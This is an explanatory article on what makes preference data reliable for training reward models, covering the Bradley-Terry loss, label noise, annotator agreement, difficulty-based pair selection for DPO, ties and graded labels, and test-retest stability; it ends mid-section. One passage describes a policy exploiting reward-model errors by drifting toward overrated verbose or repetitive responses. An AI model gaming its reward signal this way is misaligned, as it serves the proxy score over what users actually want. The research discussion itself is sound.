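# What makes preference data good enough to train a reward model

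## From a human comparison to a trained reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt somebody preferred. They then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which is the language model that people talk to. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

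Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Few people could write the ideal reply to a grieving stranger, but most can say which of two attempts is kinder. However, the reward model learns nearly everything about what people want from those judgments, so any fault in them can end up in the policy.

### One pair, from prompt to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources because political positions change. The participant preferred GPT-4's response.

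That is a complete preference pair, with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It doesn't include a reason for the choice. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is not, but the chosen one is also more polite, more cautious and many times longer. From this pair alone, a reward model could learn to reward length or caution instead of truth. It can learn the difference only from other pairs, in which a short correct answer is chosen over a long wrong one.

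Companies collect such pairs in bulk. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, over some 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgments. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. Other projects ask for a graded answer ("A is much better", "A is slightly better"), and some allow a tie. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces these answers to chosen and rejected before training.

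Paid annotators are now only one source of labels. Lambert writes that a typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs over several batches, and that much of the first batches is thrown out. Users also supply labels when they choose between two responses in ChatGPT or vote on Arena, a public comparison site. Language models supply many more, including the feedback in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that such labels can match human ones on summarization and dialogue at a much lower cost, although the labeling model's biases then enter the data.

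For mathematics and code, developers have partly stopped using preferences. Instead, a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and developers use the result directly as the reward, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. This works only where somebody can write the check, so tone, helpfulness and most questions of safety still depend on preferences.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

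To get from choices to scores, reward models borrow a formula that statisticians have used since 1952 to rate competitors from the results of their matches. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards, the reward margin:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

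The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any margin into a probability between 0 and 1. A margin of zero gives 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels it was given become as probable as possible. For one pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the participant's choice is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. Training then moves the two scores further apart, and the gradient with respect to the margin has size $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. If the participant had clicked the wrong button, the margin of chosen over rejected would be −0.8, the loss would be 1.17, and the gradient would have size 0.69 and move the scores in the wrong direction. When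 the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore produces a gradient more than twice as large as the right label would.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook that shares its title with the survey), adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The size of the margin corresponds to how votes split. If 100 people label the same pair and 73 choose A, the margin with the lowest total loss is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99. With a single label, no finite margin minimizes the loss for that pair, which keeps falling as the margin grows. The influence of other, similar pairs limits the margin, as does the common practice of stopping after one pass through the data.

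Unlike competitors, who meet many opponents, a response is typically compared with one other response, or a handful, and never appears again. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why the Bradley-Terry formula should apply to such sparse comparisons. In practice, the network links responses that were never compared with each other. Developers replace the output layer of a trained language model with a small one that produces a single number, so that responses with similar internal representations get similar scores.

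The last step is the policy. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the same model before this stage of training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The participant's judgment about South African presidents therefore affects the policy only through the scores the reward model gives to other answers to other questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the policy itself, using the change in a response's log-probability relative to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place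 of its reward. DPO still depends on the preference labels and the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### What the pipeline assumes

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in this procedure: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Using a single score adds a fourth assumption, that one number can represent the pooled answers.

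Annotators must have a preference, and it must be stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that each pair has a fixed probability of one response being preferred, and that disagreement is noise that enough labels will average out. This is plausible for the South African question, which has a factual answer, but not for a choice between two routine greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that such content gives annotators no basis for a preference, yet they must still answer, and their answers look like any others in the dataset.

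The wording of the task partly determines whether it captures the preference. If annotators are told to pick the more "helpful" response, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Each may be perfectly consistent even though they are answering different questions.

Pooling is harder to defend because the formula above has no term for who is judging. A common fix multiplies the margin by a number $\beta$ for each annotator's reliability. At our margin of 0.8, an annotator with $\beta = 2$ picks the better response 83% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ only 60%. This allows for carelessness but still gives every annotator the same underlying ranking. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to work in social choice theory that treats the method of pooling as a decision about values, because it determines which of several acceptable judgments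 the system learns.

The single score traces back to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that preferences satisfying a few axioms behave as if they maximized one utility function. Lambert concludes that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Some violations cannot be captured by any set of scores, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Others are more like lost detail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of ties and that a response keeps the same reward whatever the alternative was. Lambert still calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet the conditions, particularly where one response is clearly better.

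### Noise, disagreement and bias

When the assumptions fail, the labels go wrong in ways that need different remedies, and researchers do not always use distinct terms for them. Here, label noise means labels that contradict the judgment they were meant to record, such as those from a misclick or a choice made without reading. Disagreement means that people sincerely judge the same pair differently. Systematic bias means errors or tastes that all favor the same feature of a response.

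Random noise weakens the preference signal but doesn't reverse it, provided the noise rate is below one half. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) models this noise as a swap of the chosen and rejected responses with probability $p$, the noise rate. If 69% of correct labels favour A and 20% of labels flip at random, A still wins $0.8 \times 0.69 + 0.2 \times 0.31 = 61\%$ of the time, and the fitted margin shrinks from 0.8 to 0.46.

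Disagreement among annotators can produce the same margin as near-indifference. For example, both answers might have named Ramaphosa, one in two words and the other with GPT-4's caveats. If 60 people in 100 always prefer the short answer and 40 always prefer the careful one, the best-fitting margin is 0.41. It is also 0.41 if all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks the short answer 60% of the time. The reward model's margin therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. Researchers can distinguish them if the dataset keeps annotators' identities and repeats some questions, which is the main reason to collect such information.

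Collecting more preference data does not correct annotator bias. If annotators favor longer responses regardless of content, the bias does not cancel out across pairs, and a larger dataset only trains the reward model to reward length more consistently.

### Measuring agreement

The usual way to check labels is to have two or more annotators judge the same pairs. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they give the same label. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

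That sounds respectable until one recalls that two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives this formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The observed agreement is $P_o$, and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Take two annotators who agree on 73% of pairs, each picking the left-hand response half the time. By chance both pick left on $0.5 \times 0.5$ of the pairs and both pick right on another $0.5 \times 0.5$, so $P_e = 0.5$ and

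$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.46$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If both had picked the left-hand response 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 73% would give a kappa of only 0.16.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It divides how much the annotators actually disagreed, $D_o$, by how much they would disagree if they labeled at random, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1, so $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. In the balanced example it is $1 - 0.27/0.5$, again 0.46 apart from a small-sample correction. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with graded scales on which a near miss counts for less than a reversal. This flexibility also means that alpha can't be calculated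 from percentage agreement alone. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators on a preference task agreed 59% of the time with an alpha of 0.25, whereas the same agreement on two evenly used labels would give 0.18.

Researchers often label these values "fair", "moderate" or "substantial", but James reports that the thresholds are not universally accepted and suit subjective tasks badly. More fundamentally, annotators can agree with each other and still be judging the wrong thing. For example, a team that always picks the longer response has a kappa of 1. Screening annotators doesn't guarantee higher agreement either. OpenAI hired a second group of contractors without giving them its screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group.

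### Three meanings of "good enough"

One test of preference data is whether a reward model trained on them can predict labels it has not seen. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four and tested it on the fifth. It was 72.4% accurate for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for the fifth group, so most of what it had learned was common to the labellers.

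The InstructGPT reward model's 72.4% could be close to the highest achievable score or more than ten points below it, and the 72.6% agreement between people is not enough to tell which. Suppose that on every pair each annotator independently picks the more popular response 84% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 73% of pairs, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of individual labels. Suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They again agree on 73% of pairs, but now no model can match more than 73% of individual labels.

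A more demanding standard is that the reward model ranks new kinds of responses correctly and with sensible confidence, so that when it gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred about 70% of the time. High accuracy on held-out labels does not guarantee this. When Shen and colleagues enlarged four public datasets, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose, but results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. When 30% of the labels were deliberately flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their held-out accuracy but lost confidence, with their predicted probabilities clustering around 0.5.

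Developers train a reward model to get a better policy, and Lambert calls the reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for that goal. Training pushes the policy toward whatever responses score highest, including ones unlike any in the data. Liu and colleagues describe how this concentrates the policy on responses that the reward model overrates, so even a reward model with small average errors can lead to verbose or repetitive text that people dislike. Conversely, InstructGPT's reward model mispredicted more than a quarter of the labels, yet InstructGPT's responses won 73.4% of comparisons against a baseline trained only on human-written demonstrations. OpenAI's own labellers judged those comparisons, but contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

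## How hard each comparison is

The choice between Zuma and Ramaphosa is easy for anyone who follows the news, but an annotator who has never heard of either man has to look them up, even though one answer is right and the other wrong. If both answers had named Ramaphosa, looking things up would not have helped, because the answers would have been almost equally good. A pair that every human annotator finds obvious can still be too hard for the model being trained, for instance because the prompt is in a language the model barely handles.

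Researchers call all of these pairs difficult, but each kind causes a different problem. The label on a near-tie is close to random. A pair that needs checking may be mislabeled if nobody checked it. A pair beyond the model's ability may harm training even if its label is correct. Advice about "difficult" pairs therefore depends on which kind the researchers measured.

### Near-ties

In the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer the better response with probability $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. Close to zero, this is almost a straight line:

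$$\sigma(m) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{4}$$

At a margin of 0.1, an annotator picks the better response 52.5% of the time, so a single label carries almost no information about which response is better. A developer would need about 1,100 annotators for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At a margin of 2, a single annotator is right 88% of the time, and a majority of three is right 96% of the time.

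Pairs of responses with similar ratings are common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models had rated the two responses less than one point apart in about half the pairs in UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset from the data company Argilla.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels are less reliable when the margin is small. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of human judgments, and asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs and matched the human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest margins, it gave the same answer every time on more than half and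 matched the label 83% of the time. The difference is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the reward model was trained on those same labels, and training tends to widen the margin on pairs whose labels fit the general pattern.

A wrong label on a near-tie does little harm, because a policy that learns to prefer the slightly worse response loses very little quality. Near-ties can even be useful in bulk. When the margin between two scores is zero, either label produces a gradient of size 0.5, and over many similar pairs with random labels these gradients cancel, which leaves the scores close together, as they should be. Suppose that many pairs consist of two correct answers, one of which opens with "Certainly!". If annotators split evenly, the reward model learns to give the opening no weight. Without such pairs, nothing in the data stops it from scoring the opening highly. This works only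 if annotators choose at random and don't break ties by, say, length.

DPO works poorly when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against GPT-4 Turbo's. One suspected cause is that DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected response's probability falls further.

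For the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a gap below 0.5, they ignored the rejected response and trained the model to imitate the chosen one. This did better than ordinary DPO on three benchmarks, so the pairs still contained responses worth imitating, even if comparing them was of little use. Imitation would presumably not help when both responses are bad.

### Pairs that need checking

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduce a pair from the Argilla dataset in which the prompt is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response gives the correct sum, 438,869,799,503,737, while the rejected response gives 44,516,431,106,432, about a tenth of that.

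A wrong sum is worthless, so the reward margin between a correct answer and an incorrect one should be very large. But annotators who don't do the addition can only judge by how the two answers look. If they split evenly, the best-fitting margin is zero, as it would be for a near-tie, and here that error is serious. More labels from people who don't check the sum won't correct it. Annotators need time, references or a tool that does the checking.

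A large gap between the reward scores of two answers doesn't show that the pair was easy to compare or that its label is right. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a pair in which the reward model that supplied the labels had scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one.

Results on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, suggest how common this is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 36 reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human preferences. None ranked more than 60% of the mathematics pairs or 57% of the code pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The best reached 74% on chat and 91% on safety. The models were fairly small and trained on general-purpose data, but the results show why developers prefer to check correctness by running a program.

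### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learned it. For each of 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, they recorded the training step after which a model trained with DPO always ranked the pair correctly by a set margin. They did this in 40 runs, training each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

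Tracking a whole dataset this way would take too long, so the team used a faster measure called validation loss. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and computed its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. A high average means that a model trained on similar data still ranks the pair wrongly, or only just correctly. For each of the four models, the correlation between validation loss and the learning order was about 0.93.

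Selective DPO trains only on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, starting with the easiest. On UltraFeedback, it used the easiest half of the pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer responses.

| Training on UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO after flipping suspect labels | 15.4% | 19.1% |
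| Selective DPO, easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Shuffling the easy half worked about as well as sorting it, so most of the gain came from leaving the hard pairs out.

Correcting the labels that a separate reward model flagged as wrong helped little, as the middle row shows. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs did not help either. The team concluded that most of these pairs exceed the model's ability rather than being mislabeled. The flip is weak evidence for that, though, because if 40% of the hard labels were wrong, flipping all of them would make 60% wrong. Some of the very hardest pairs do look mislabeled. In one, the rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen response is a gushing paragraph that begins "Oh my gosh!".

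The results for models of different sizes are more convincing. On the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to keep was about 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for a 7-billion model and 81% for a 14-billion model. If the extra pairs had merely been mislabeled, a larger model should not have benefited from them.

Selective DPO lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.7% to 14.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 30.4%. Part of the drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. But many of the discarded pairs involved calculation, and keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Filtering out pairs that are hard for the model can therefore also remove pairs that reward correctness. Gao and colleagues add that their method tends to produce longer responses, and that they tested it only with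 DPO and not with a separate reward model.

### The case for keeping the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. Their measure uses the quantity that DPO puts in place of a reward, known as the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward gap $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Qi and colleagues computed it with a preference-trained Llama-3 model, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained other models on those pairs.

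They argue that the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is close to zero when the gap $\Delta$ is large and positive, so the model has little left to learn from such a pair. This factor is one half when the gap is zero and keeps growing as the gap becomes negative, where the scoring model prefers the rejected response. The method therefore ranks those pairs highest. Wrong labels also tend to produce negative gaps, so a pair with a large gradient will change the model a lot but can make it worse.

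The team first trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Models trained on the selected tenth scored higher than those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but they beat models trained on the full data on only one, by 70.6% to 70.1%. They were worse than the full-data models at judging reasoning on every dataset, with the largest drop on Skywork, from 83.5% to 61.4%.

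The results were better with DPO: the selected tenth roughly matched the full data on two datasets and beat it on the other two. The largest gain in adjusted win rate was again on Skywork, from 18.1% to 20.6%. However, a random tenth of Skywork reached 19.6%, so more than half of that gain came from training on less data rather than from how the pairs were selected.

On SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit, training on the hardest 10% of pairs gave a RewardBench score of 70.6%, but training on the hardest 5% gave only 62.8%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, because that 5% still contained about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection that scored 73.3%. A plausible explanation is that bad labels are concentrated among the pairs with the very smallest gaps.

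### Large and consistent differences

Lin and colleagues started from the fact that most datasets have one label per pair. If a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the chosen response, the loss ought to give weight $p$ to that label and $1-p$ to the opposite one. With a single label, the chosen response gets all the weight. They derived the mean squared difference between the two losses:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\cdot \mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

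Under this formula, the error is smallest when $p$ is high on average and varies little, so the paper recommends pairs with large, consistent margins.

The derivation treats $p$ and $m$ as unrelated, although the Bradley-Terry model makes $p$ a function of $m$. With that dependence included, the error on a single pair, $(1-p)\,m$, is zero for an exact tie and peaks at about 0.28 when the margin is near 1.3, which would not favor dropping near-ties. The conclusion that near-ties should be dropped follows more naturally from the gradients, because a single label for the preferred response overstates the gradient by $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.12 at a margin of 2.

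One experiment trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the scores it gave the two responses, and trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. It then trained policies against these reward models and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with the chosen responses in the test data.

| Policy | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset | Share kept in the large-margin subset |
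|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Choosing how much data to keep after seeing the test results inflates the method's measured gain, but the random subsets had the same advantage and gained far less. The win rate generally rose as the team removed small-margin pairs, peaked when about 50% to 60% of the data remained, and then fell. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model trained on less data than this learned too simple a preference, as we would expect if it learns from near-ties which differences don't matter.

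The filtered reward models were no more accurate on test pairs than the original one, but they gave the chosen response a higher probability on average. The paper calls this average probability "calibrated accuracy". However, more confidence at the same accuracy is not better calibration, so the case for the method depends on how well the policies perform.

### Responses that resemble each other

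One could also judge difficulty from the text alone. Shen and colleagues turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair. They trained reward models on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often improved the accuracy of a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with 1 billion or more.

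That fits the finding that larger models can use harder pairs. But the similarity of two responses is a poor measure of how close they are in quality. The two sums above differ in little but their digits, while two good poems on the same subject may share few words.

### How far definitions explain the conflict

The three selection rules treat the same pair differently. In this table, the "scoring model" is whichever model computes the loss, gap or margin.

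| Type of pair | Selective DPO | Smallest implicit gap | Largest reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and the scoring model agrees with the label | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
| Near-tie | Depends on the cutoff | Keeps after the pairs with negative gaps | Drops |
| Label is right, scoring model is confidently wrong | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
| Label is wrong, scoring model is confidently right | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |

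The last two rows are identical. None of these rules can distinguish a correct label that the model predicts incorrectly from a wrong label on a pair where the model's prediction is right.

Different definitions of difficulty explain how Lin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues could remove different pairs and both report gains. When Gao's team sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, the three groups overlapped heavily in reward margin and GPT-4 rating gap. Near-ties and pairs that are hard for the model are therefore mostly different pairs. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on selecting preference data, likewise reports only a weak correlation between implicit margins and those of an external reward model.

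 The implicit margins of two Llama models of different sizes, by contrast, agreed closely in *Less is More*.

Selective DPO discards the pairs that the smallest-gap rule keeps. Different definitions of difficulty don't explain this disagreement. Validation loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, so the pairs with the highest loss are also those with the smallest implicit gap. Model size can't explain it either, since both teams used DPO to train models of about 8 billion parameters.

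The two teams used different models to compute the gap. Gao's team used models trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss means that a pair conflicts with the rest of the data. Qi's team used a model that had learned its preferences elsewhere, so a small gap may point to something the dataset could add to what that model had learned. This interpretation is a guess, since nobody has tested it by swapping the scoring models. Qi's paper does include a baseline under Gao's name, but it describes the method as selection by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works.

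For DPO on models of this size, the evidence for dropping the hardest pairs is stronger, because the gains are larger and the experiments on model size and ordering support the explanation. For separate reward models, keeping the pairs with large margins gave the best results and led to better policies in all three tests by Lin and colleagues. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps mostly scored lower than those trained on all the data.

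Huang and colleagues combine two of the measures by subtracting the absolute implicit margin from the absolute margin of an external reward model. This favors pairs with a clear difference that the policy has not yet learned. The absolute values matter when the two models disagree about which answer is better. In the pair where the reward model favored the wrong answer by 6.2, the policy favored the right one by 5.5. A signed difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and would put this mislabeled pair near the top. With absolute values the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this score worked better than selecting pairs by either margin alone.

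Working pipelines often use a simple score cutoff. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers of a recent family of Japanese models sampled four responses to each prompt and had a language model judge score them. They paired the best response with the worst and kept a helpfulness pair only if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. This removes most near-ties but doesn't address answers that the judge failed to check.

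### Recording difficulty instead of discarding it

Developers can also let annotators report that a choice was close, and keep the pair. The simplest way is to offer a tie. A standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model then adds a parameter $k > 1$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(m - \ln k), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(m - \ln k) - \sigma(-m - \ln k)$$

With $k = 5$, two responses with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time, and each wins one time in six. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which uses this value in a reward model for generated video, reports that the ordinary formula often gives tied pairs sizeable margins, while the extended one keeps them near zero. The evidence for text is weaker. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modeling ties, but its experiments used no human-labeled data with ties because collecting it was too expensive.

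Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, avoided close comparisons between videos by having annotators pass or fail one video at a time. Five annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.49 on this task, against 0.35 when they compared two videos. The team then paired the labeled videos and trained the reward model to score every pass above every fail. They also trained it to give two passes equal scores, by setting the target probability to 0.5. This is meant to stop a few good videos from getting inflated scores, which would lead a policy to imitate those videos. They did not treat two fails as a tie, because one failed video can be much worse than another.

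Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" give more information than a tie option. Developers who use them have mostly chosen the value of each grade by hand. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a fixed amount from the difference between the two responses' scores when computing the loss, ranging from 0 for the weakest preference to 3 for the strongest. HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Other developers turn each grade into a probability that the preferred response is better, such as 65% for the weakest preference and 95% for the strongest.

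Afsharrad and colleagues let the training process find these numbers. Their ordinal model divides the range of possible margins with thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ and their mirror images below zero. The probability of "slightly better", for example, is

$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - m) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - m)$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the margin is 1. The model then predicts "about equal" 20% of the time, "slightly better" 24%, "better" 26% and "much better" 12%, and the other response wins the remaining 18%. With a single threshold at $\ln k$, the model becomes the tie model above. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model, and a penalty keeps the thresholds from growing without limit.

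The team trained three language models on each of two datasets with seven grades and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, for 12 comparisons in total. The ordinal model with mirrored thresholds beat the best of the three older methods in 7 of the 12. Its average score ranged from 3.9 points below that method's to 4.1 points above, so its advantage over these hand-tuned methods is modest.

The gain was larger over the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the grades. In the one setting the team examined, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282. The average margin on the remaining errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5, although part of that drop may come from the penalty on the thresholds, which also limits the scale of the scores. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. When the team fitted thresholds to reward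 models already trained with the older methods, the best came within one grade only 49% of the time.

The ordinal model also tolerates annotators who use the scale differently than the scale's designers intended. When the team shifted between 25% and 100% of the training labels by one grade, the model's thresholds adjusted to the shift, so the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. The score with the original labels was 84.3%.

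## When one annotator's answers are unstable

Grades and tie options record how sure an annotator was at the time, but not whether the same person would give the same answer again. Researchers usually check this with a test-retest, by having annotators judge some items again after a delay and comparing the two sets of answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that this takes time and money. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used RLHF datasets lack such repeats.

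### The same pairs three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test-retest of pairwise preferences. The researchers collected about 1,000 comparisons from 87 people. Each participant supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history, and a language model wrote two responses to each, one with access to stored facts about that person and one without. Participants compared the two responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

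Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both grades | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants had good reason to hold a preference because the questions were their own, and a language model had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so 68% is low. But the sample is small. The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the judgments coming from only ten people. The gap between the two grades could be due to chance. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as a change, so participants may have reversed their preference in fewer than 32% of cases.

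Suppose a participant has a usual choice on each pair and makes it with probability $q$. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 68% when $q$ is 0.8. By the same formula, $q$ is 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better", or a little higher if some of the changed answers were ties. Some developers treat their strongest grade as a 95% probability that the preferred response is better, which is too confident on this evidence.

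The researchers therefore kept only the 291 clear preferences for their reward model. The model predicted 72.8% of them, about the rate at which participants repeated their own clear choices.

Self-agreement also affects how we should read agreement between people. If two annotators choose response A with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their answers are independent, then

$$\frac{\text{self}_1 + \text{self}_2}{2} - \text{mutual} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

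where "self" is how often an annotator repeats an answer and "mutual" is how often the two agree with each other. When two people have identical tastes, the right-hand side is zero, so they agree with each other no more often than they agree with themselves. If InstructGPT's contractors, with their 72.6% agreement, were as unstable as these ten participants, instability alone would be enough to explain their disagreement. The tasks were different, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an agreement figure means little without a self-agreement figure beside it.

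The formula assumes that annotators' habits stay fixed between the two occasions, but sometimes they change. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective texts were and later rated the same texts again. The correlation between the two annotators' second ratings was 0.68, higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second ratings. Presumably their standards had shifted in the same direction.

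### Accidental repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Repeats sometimes occur by accident, and Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for them. In PRISM, participants scored each response on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

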